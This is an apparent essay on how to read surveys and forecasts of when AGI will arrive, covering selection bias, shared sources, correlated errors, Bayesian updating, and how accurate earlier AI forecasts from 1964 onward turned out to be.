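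|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 95% | 70% |
| Somewhat likely | 26% | 70% | 55% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 24% | 30% | 45% |
| Very unlikely | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Average, leaving out "don't know" | | 48% | 49% |

The two groups have nearly identical averages, but the same news could affect their survey results very differently. Suppose an impressive new AI model makes everyone raise their estimate by ten points. In the group whose views are far apart, nobody crosses 50%, so the share answering "likely" stays at 45%. In the group whose views are close together, everyone who said "somewhat unlikely" raises their estimate from 45% to 55%, and the share answering "likely" jumps to 69%. A newspaper would probably report the second result as a dramatic change of opinion, although everyone in both groups changed their estimate by the same modest amount.

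Readers can misread a majority in the same way. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036, but that doesn't mean they gave it a 58% chance. If everyone had thought the chance was 55%, all of them could have said yes. If those who said yes put the chance at 50% or more, and everyone else put it at 50% or less, the group's average could be anything from 29% (0.58 × 50%, with the rest at zero) to 79% (0.58 × 100%, plus 0.42 × 50%).

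Elon's respondents split almost evenly on whether AGI was likely by 2040 and on whether an existential risk was likely, but the published tables don't show how the answers to the two questions overlap. The share who thought both were likely could be anywhere from zero to 45%.

An organiser can resolve these ambiguities by asking each respondent for a percentage and publishing the full distribution. Peaks near 10% and 90% would show two camps, while a single peak near 50% would show a group that is unsure. If the organiser also releases anonymised individual answers, readers can see whether those who expect AGI soonest are the most worried about it.

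### How prepared they are

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies asked its network the most relevant questions about preparedness, but its public summary doesn't show whether members felt ready, or whether those who knew most about AGI felt more or less ready than the others.

The 2025 World Economic Forum and OECD survey of foresight professionals is about using AI in foresight work, not about AGI. Among respondents who used AI this way, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. Some 27% said their organisation was working with others to develop AI-enabled foresight, and another 34% said it planned to.

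None of this shows whether an organisation is ready for AGI. A consultancy might use chatbots every day but have no plan for what to do if clients could get the same advice from an AI for almost nothing. It would still look much better prepared on the survey's measures than a defence ministry that has rehearsed its response to an AI-assisted attack but bans its foresight staff from using chatbots to protect confidential information.

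Using AI tools may affect how futurists think about AGI. Most survey respondents used AI for fairly simple research tasks, and some of these users said it sped up their work by about 10% to 15%. Respondents also complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles to look ahead. People who know AI mainly as a slightly unreliable research tool might find it harder to take AGI seriously, or they might have a realistic view of AI's limits. The survey didn't ask about AGI, so it can't show which.

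Elon's newer canvassing asked about people in general, not organisations. Of those who responded, 53% thought most people would be somewhat or very resilient in adjusting to AI's larger role, and 45% expected little or no resilience. The answers are hard to interpret because, as Anderson and Rainie note, many respondents expected people to accept AI's influence passively and feel no need to be resilient. A respondent could regard that as a smooth adjustment and answer "very resilient", or regard it as a complete failure to cope.

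The futurists who wrote essays for the canvassing also disagreed. Bronwyn Williams, director of foresight at the South African consultancy Flux Trends, thought people would "happily surrender" their agency. Gerd Leonhard of The Futures Agency in Zurich expected most people to hand over their thinking and social lives to AI, and thought democracy would die as a result. Francisco Jariego, a futurist in Madrid, was more hopeful, and thought later generations would remember this as the time when people worked out a partnership with AI.

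In their essays, respondents agreed more about what should happen. Most thought institutions should take the lead in preparing for AI, instead of leaving individuals to adapt on their own. Their proposals included independent safety audits before companies release AI systems, and areas of work reserved for humans. The essays don't show how many institutions have started to act on these recommendations.

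Some essayists used language models to help with their responses. Of the 197 who answered a question about this, 19% said they had used one to some extent and 7% said it had made a significant difference to their response. If the same argument appears in many essays, some of the repetition may come from the language models.

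## How answers reflect the community that gives them

AI Impacts, unlike Elon University and the Atlantic Council, published futurists' dates for AGI separately, in a collection of public predictions sorted by the predictor's line of work. The futurists expected human-level AI about twenty years sooner than most AI researchers and seventy years sooner than people outside the field. Planners should listen to the futurists if they knew something the others didn't, but should discount their dates if people who expect dramatic change are simply more likely to become futurists.

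### Futurists in a collection of public predictions

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The numbers of predictions come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which gives 2030 instead of 2031 for futurists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the original collection of 95 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few others, leaving 65 from all periods. It then grouped the predictors as best it could by their apparent research and activities.

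Few of these people had named a year by which AI was 50% likely, so AI Impacts recorded the earliest year in which each statement implied that AI would probably exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" was recorded as 2045. But if an interviewer asked whether AI would exist by 2060 and the person said yes, AI Impacts recorded 2060, even if the person expected AI by 2020. Some of the recorded dates are therefore too late.

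Six predictions are too few to learn much from about futurists. Even if AI Impacts had drawn the six at random from the whole profession, a 95% confidence interval for the profession's median would have to run from the earliest of the six dates to the latest.

People also made these predictions over a period of at least 12 years. Someone who said "in thirty years" in 2000 was predicting 2030, while someone who said the same in 2012 was predicting 2042. If the futurists made their predictions earlier than the AI researchers, that explains part of the gap between them. It could account for about a decade, but not for the seventy years between futurists and everyone else.

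A collection of public statements is also skewed towards early dates. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will leave it out. When AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave dates that were later, typically by around a decade. The only survey in the comparison that included futurists had a median of 2050, within the range of comparable public statements (2030 to 2062).

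### Groups polled in 2026

More recent surveys compare other groups, with larger samples. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of its LEAP panel when AGI would arrive. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming that it did. The definition was strict. The AI system had to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

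- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

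All of these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50% later than 2050. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). On the experts' figures, that happens in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

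AI safety leaders gave much earlier dates than the LEAP experts. In February 2026, the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of threats to humanity's survival, polled its attendees, and 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, so every answer was earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

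Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found far smaller differences between professions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 AI policy researchers, along with those of 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers.

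| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| Public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

Superforecasters gave rapid progress an average probability of 12.6%, economists 14% and the public 18.1%. These averages differ by less than six percentage points, while the middle half of the economists' answers spans 13. Knowing that someone is an economist is therefore little help in predicting how fast they expect AI to improve.

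The groups disagreed much more about policy. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, although the two groups' economic forecasts were fairly similar. Futurists and economists who recommend different policies to a planner may therefore still expect similar futures.

### Differences that come from definitions

The 59 safety leaders and the LEAP experts gave median dates 17 years apart, but they were answering different questions.

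| | Safety leaders | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | More than 90% of job roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| When it counts | When such machines could be built | When a system is on the market and most of the panel agrees it is AGI |
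| Median year | 2033 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

LEAP's question is harder to satisfy in most respects, which should make its dates later, but easier in two, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. One safety leader would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer-based jobs. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, but the gap between 2047 and 2116 in the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that wording alone can easily move dates by 17 years.

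Because of LEAP's condition about agreement, panellists' answers also depend on what they expect other panellists to conclude. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows how much this can matter, using an earlier question. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. She should then give a 36% chance that the panel will declare rapid progress (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). Likewise, someone who expects LEAP's version of AGI in 2040, but thinks the panel will take another five years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2045.

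Differing definitions can't explain differences between groups that answered the same question. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians are only three years apart. The groups in the study by Karger and colleagues also used the same definitions, and they barely differed on AI progress.

Two people can also agree about AI progress and disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the uncertainty in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 was individual economists' own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. The researchers acknowledge that different interpretations of "rapid progress" would inflate the 16%. Still, asking only for the date of AGI would miss most of what these economists disagreed about.

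### Better information

Some groups may expect AGI sooner because they know more. Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, for example, and AGI researchers may understand the remaining problems better than anyone else.

This doesn't explain futurists' early dates very well. In AI Impacts' collection, futurists and AGI researchers gave almost the same median year, though most futurists presumably knew far less about the research. Either predicting an early date doesn't depend on technical knowledge, or the futurists had picked up the AGI researchers' views.

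Proximity to the technology also made little difference in the study by Karger and colleagues, where AI company staff and AI policy researchers gave nearly the same range of probabilities as economists. This is weak evidence, because the published ranges combine the two AI groups, and the economists weren't typical, since 67 of the 69 worked on AI, economic growth or technological change.

LEAP asked the same panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters may have been catching up on evidence that the experts had seen first, but they could also have moved because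 they had read the experts' opinions. The best test of whether a group has better information is whether its past forecasts came true.

### Believers entering the field

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers therefore tend to be people who were optimistic about AI before they knew much about it, and that this is especially true of AGI researchers.

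Suppose 1,000 computer scientists expect AGI in 40 years on average, and the 100 most optimistic, who expect it in 20, go to work on it. The remaining 900 now average about 42 years. A survey would show AGI researchers expecting AGI about 22 years sooner than their colleagues, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Nearly all of that gap comes from the AGI researchers, whose average is 20 years below that of the original group.

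AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' predictions in its collection as a rough upper limit on this bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts couldn't rule out that the researchers' expertise explained the gaps instead.

This kind of selection is strongest in communities that formed around AGI itself. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a poll of 60 people from a 2011 AGI conference with over 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, by whatever definition they preferred, and about 85% thought it would be good for humanity. The safety leaders of 2026 also expected AGI soon but were far more worried, so a community's view of the risk can't be inferred from when it expects AGI.

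Futurists fall somewhere between these groups and an ordinary profession. Someone who thinks the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty has little reason to become a futurist, but people also join the field to work on pensions, transport or climate. To measure this self-selection, a university that teaches foresight could ask its new foresight students when they expect AGI and compare their answers with those of new students in other departments. The course couldn't explain earlier dates given in the first week, but if the students' dates moved earlier during the course, they would have learned something or picked up the views of the people around them.

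### Shared reading and speakers

Many people who give an AGI date got it partly from someone else. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports a survey of 91 users of two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. Asked whose views on timelines they relied on most, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, which would make their views only partly independent.

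The survey probably understates how much people rely on each other. Someone who names a less famous forecaster may be relying on a person who relies on Cotra. Respondents may also like to think they worked out their own view. One reader commented that their view owed a lot to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, even when they believed it was their own. Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the two forums.

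Nobody has published a similar survey of futurists, but the same few people appear repeatedly in the work on AGI that reaches futurists. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the poll at the 2011 conference, and David Wood, whose London Futurists co-organised the 2022 survey, both contributed to The Millennium Project's AGI study. Futurists who follow this work will hear many of the same arguments.

Organisers can add to the problem. Before the February 2026 summit, they sent attendees a reading list that included memos by prominent members of their community. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook, shown them these memos and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. The survey would have been easier to defend if everyone had answered before receiving the reading list.

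A narrow range of answers in such a group may reflect shared sources more than strong evidence. Half of the summit's respondents gave dates within five years of each other. But in early 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the people forum users relied on most, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People with very wide ranges can still give nearly the same median, especially if they have all read the same forecasters.

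### Professional incentives

The heads of AI companies have an interest in predicting early dates, which help them attract money and staff. LEAP's first report compared their predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029 with the later dates its own experts gave. But this interest doesn't seem to affect everyone in the industry equally. An executive who talks to investors has more to gain from a bold prediction than an engineer who fills in a questionnaire, and *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

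Futurists' work can give them reasons to play AGI up or down. A futurist who lives on speaking fees probably gets more bookings by predicting upheaval than by predicting that little will change, while one who works for an insurer may lose the board's attention by bringing up AGI at all. Survey organisers could at least ask respondents whether they earn money from talks about AI, and compare the answers of those who do with the rest.

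AI Impacts tested whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes because they hope to see it. If so, older people would predict shorter waits. In its collection of predictions, the correlation between age and the predicted wait was almost exactly zero (−0.017).

### Reluctance to look odd

People may also adjust their answers to fit what they think colleagues will accept. A futurist in a finance ministry who privately expects AGI in 2029 might say 2040 to seem sensible. Someone at an AGI conference who expects it in 2090 might say 2050 for the same reason. Both would be relying on their impressions of what colleagues believe, and those impressions can be badly wrong.

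For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced large language models, in May and June 2022. They asked whether respondents agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues would. One statement was that existing techniques, with enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% of respondents did.

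The answer format can't explain this gap. Respondents guessed in bands of 20 percentage points, and the researchers counted each guess as the middle of its band. A correct guess would have counted as 10%, so the true average guess can't have been close to 17%. The likelier reason is that enthusiasts for scaling were more visible than sceptics. Even respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, slightly more than any other group.

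Respondents were much better at guessing their colleagues' views on AGI. Their guesses were close to the actual figures: 58% agreed that AGI should be a priority for the field, and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it. Respondents knew that AGI divided them, so they had little reason to hide either view. However, the survey deliberately left AGI undefined, so people on opposite sides may have had different things in mind.

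The results cover 327 researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. The real share who believed in scaling may have been higher than 17%, but it would have to be nearly three times as high to match the guesses.

The answers also varied within the field, even among people who publish at the same conferences. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 31% in Europe. A survey of futurists that draws most of its respondents from one country could miss a difference of this size.

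People in AI Impacts' collection don't seem to have hidden early dates in public to avoid looking odd. If they had, they should have given earlier dates in relatively anonymous surveys than in public. Their survey dates were mostly the same or later.

Organisers of futurist surveys could easily ask respondents to guess each other's answers. After asking when AGI will arrive, they could ask what share of other respondents will give a date before 2040. If respondents greatly overestimate that share, people who expect AGI soon are probably getting more attention than their numbers justify.

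### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Averaging many answers works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where every pair of respondents has the same error correlation, the smaller number is:

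> n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of respondents, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two respondents' errors. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the truth. If each respondent's error has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each person's error is partly shared with the other n − 1. Setting the result equal to σ²/n_eff and solving for n_eff gives the formula.

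The 2022 survey by Fast Future and London Futurists had 199 respondents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would count as about five independent people (199 / (1 + 198 × 0.2) = 4.9).

| Error correlation | What 199 respondents are worth | What 398 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 398 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, a survey of any size is no more informative than a survey of five independent respondents (1/ρ), so doubling an already large sample adds almost nothing.

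If individual dates are typically wrong by about 20 years and the errors are independent, the average of 199 answers will typically be wrong by only 1.4 years. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the average will typically be wrong by about nine years. Averaging then removes most of the error particular to each person, typically about 18 years, but leaves the roughly nine years that come from shared books, talks and assumptions.

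The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real value for futurists. A single survey can't reveal it, because a shared error moves everyone's answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. To measure it, someone would have to compare many of the group's forecasts with the outcomes.

Drawing respondents from several communities helps more than recruiting extra people from one. If the errors of people in the same community have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred members of one futurist network give about as much information as five independent people. Twenty people from each of five communities would give about as much as 21 independent people if errors were uncorrelated between communities. In practice the gain would be smaller, because futurists, economists and AI researchers all read some of the same news.

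A group that has read a good report should give better answers than one that hasn't, but planners go wrong when they count the same evidence repeatedly. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker can combine the opinions of experts who share information. If two advisers both expect AGI by 2035 because they read the same forecast, the second adviser's agreement gives a minister hardly any more reason to believe it.

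### How far a community's answer should move a planner

Bayes' rule shows how much to change a belief given new evidence. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, meaning within ten years, and then learns that most futurists in a survey say it is. Futurists might well say that even if AGI were far away. Assume there is a 0.8 probability that most would say "soon" if AGI were near, and a 0.6 probability if it weren't. The planner's new estimate is:

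> (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The survey changes the planner's estimate by only six percentage points. All three inputs are made up for illustration. The table shows how the result changes for communities with other habits.

| Chance that most say "soon" if AGI is near | Chance that most say "soon" if it isn't | Planner's estimate if most say "soon" | Planner's estimate if most say "not soon" |
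|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |

When a community usually says "soon", a planner learns more from it when it says "not soon". In the first row, "soon" raises the planner's estimate from 30% to 36%, while "not soon" lowers it to 18%. The reverse is true for a cautious community, like the one in the last row. If most of a group of economists who rarely expect dramatic change said AGI was near, the planner should take much more notice than if most attendees of an AGI conference did.

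Planners can also go wrong by applying the rule repeatedly to the same community. Suppose five surveys reach largely the same futurists, and each finds that most of them expect AGI soon. A planner who treats the surveys as independent will raise their estimate from 30% to 64%. If the same people gave the same answers for the same reasons each time, the right estimate is still 36%, the same as after one survey.

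Real values for the probabilities in the first two columns would have to come from futurists' past forecasts about other technologies. A researcher could count how often a majority said "soon" about technologies that arrived within ten years, and how often about technologies that didn't.

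## How accurate long-range opinion about AI has been

The best evidence of how far to trust a group's forecasts is how accurate its earlier ones were. Futurists' record on machine intelligence goes back to 1964, when RAND's Olaf Helmer and a consultant, Ted Gordon, used the Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Their panel expected intelligent machines decades too soon, whereas forecasters in 2025 mostly expected AI progress to be slower than it was.

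### The RAND study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, questioned six panels of experts about subjects ranging from automation to the prevention of war. They approached about 150 people and 82 answered, of whom 42 worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned 14 or 15 completed copies per round on average.

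The question closest to AGI was when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. "Comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The table gives the final answers to this and four other questions.

| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969 |
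| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers took over routine matters such as stock control, but managers kept the larger decisions |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion plant supplies a power grid |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | AI models that could read both text and diagrams reached the public only in 2023 |
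| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers but don't make anyone cleverer |

The final median forecast for the IQ machine was at least 33 years too early, and even the upper quartile was at least 23 years too early. In the previous round, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The final round moved the median further from the truth and narrowed the range so that it no longer included the correct answer. The feedback may not have caused this, since Gordon and Helmer also clarified the question between the rounds and some panellists came and went. They present the narrower range as a success for clearer wording, which was a natural view in 1964.

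The panel was probably overconfident, and its forecasts were too early. Three of the panels gave a year by which they were 90% sure each event would have happened, and it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. The median estimate for the IQ machine was 26 years away, so on this pattern the panel would have been 90% sure that it would arrive by about 2011.

Nearly all the automation panellists thought unemployment caused by automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce before 1980. Offices did automate, but US unemployment in 1979 was about 6%.

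The experts expected some changes later than they happened, so a planner couldn't have corrected the study by moving every date later. The automation panel expected electronic home delivery of newspapers after 2000, but by then many people were reading the news online. The population panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100. Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back published by RAND, that the world had 7.8 billion when she wrote, so the panel was off by about 80 years.

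Some answers can't be scored as right or wrong. Gordon and Helmer admit that they sometimes asked for the date of something bound to happen gradually. For example, one reader could say that "widespread automatic decision-making" arrived with the first airline booking systems, and another that it still hasn't arrived.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972 and 2006

Computer scientists were more cautious than the RAND panel. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from about 1972 in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence. The reported results are 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people instead. Either way, the largest group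 chose more than 50 years, meaning after about 2022, and was right.

Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Technology experts were still split roughly evenly on a similar question in 2023.

By 2006, opinion was more pessimistic. At a Dartmouth conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked 123 people for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 7% said within 25 years, 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never. Nobody can check these answers until 2056, but most of them look too pessimistic if LEAP's experts are right that AGI will arrive around 2050.

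Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Such machines didn't exist by 2022, which is consistent with the forecast because it implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the collection of 95 public predictions that AI Impacts later cleaned up and sorted by profession. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor named one. If a prediction was about something slightly different from human-level AI, such as superintelligence, he used its date unchanged.

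The paper became well known for three findings:

- Experts and non-experts gave similar predictions. Of the 62 labelled expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the other 33.
- Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the waits they predicted looked much like those in the rest of the collection.
- Predictors didn't put AI just before their own deaths, as a popular joke about the field had it. Only 22% of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

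Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts know as little as everyone else about when AI will arrive came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they used recorded how someone made a prediction, not who they were. The same AI researcher counted as an expert when giving an intuitive date and as a non-expert when giving one based on a model. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, so their paper is not evidence for the finding.

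Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by profession. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The predictions therefore still cluster after the correction, and strongly among futurists, but the data are very sparse.

The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures are bound to have fairly short waits between the prediction and the predicted date. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2030 isn't among them, even if it proves wrong. The better reason for suspicion is that people kept predicting similar waits as the decades passed. AI Impacts finds that old and new predictions, apart from the very oldest, have fairly similar distributions, and treats this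 as weak evidence that new information doesn't affect predictions much.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor predictions, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Research on expert judgement finds that people become good at a task when they repeat it often and learn quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts AGI may wait a whole career for it.

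They distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs a new insight. Managers can estimate the first kind quite well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to being solved, given its age. Fourteen years later, a mathematician proved it with AI.

### A prize problem solved early

In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. AI did so in autumn 2026. Neither outcome would have proved a 60% forecast wrong, but the event came surprisingly early in the forecast period.

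To see how surprising, suppose each expert thought the chance was the same every year from mid-2025 to the end of 2040. The chance by the end of 2026, after 1.5 of those 15.5 years, would be:

> 1 − (1 − chance by 2040)^(1.5 / 15.5)

| Chance by the end of 2040 | Implied chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 81% | 15% |

The early solution was therefore more than four times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%. If a planner knew only that the solution had come before 2041, the ratio would be 2.7, so the exact date further favours the people who expected fast progress. Experts who expected AI to improve over time would have put even less probability on 2026, so the table may understate their surprise.

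Those people could still be wrong about AGI. An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a sensible forecaster will sometimes see one. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem aren't two independent tests, because both resulted from the same improvement in AI's mathematical ability. Developers also have a clear signal to train on in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check whether a manager has handled a dispute well.

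Others besides the experts missed this too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on LEAP's panel, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### A software forecast for the end of 2026

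LEAP asked a more modest question about software, using a measure from the research organisation METR. A model has an 80% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When LEAP surveyed its panel on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

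On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for December, and an increase of another 10% would reach the experts' forecast. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of about six hours by the end of the year was on track. If he is right, the experts' median was too low by almost half.

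Respondents who answered in April may have been reasonable to expect the record to double in eight months. They didn't know that a model had already doubled it and would soon appear in the results. Access to unreleased models would have helped forecasters here, but it would have helped much less on a question about 2040.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd compared what people had expected since early 2025 with what happened, using his own March 2025 article, the forecasts he and other panellists made for LEAP, and the public statements of AI company leaders. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

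| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
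| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Undecided in October, possibly too high |

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. They underestimated the technology more than its economic effects, so planning for a sudden jump in unemployment would not have helped, even though AI improved on benchmarks faster than they expected.

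Todd traces the errors in his early forecasts to two causes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what a rise in scores meant. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same amount of progress would take a score from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala thought AGI forecasters never get to learn in this way.

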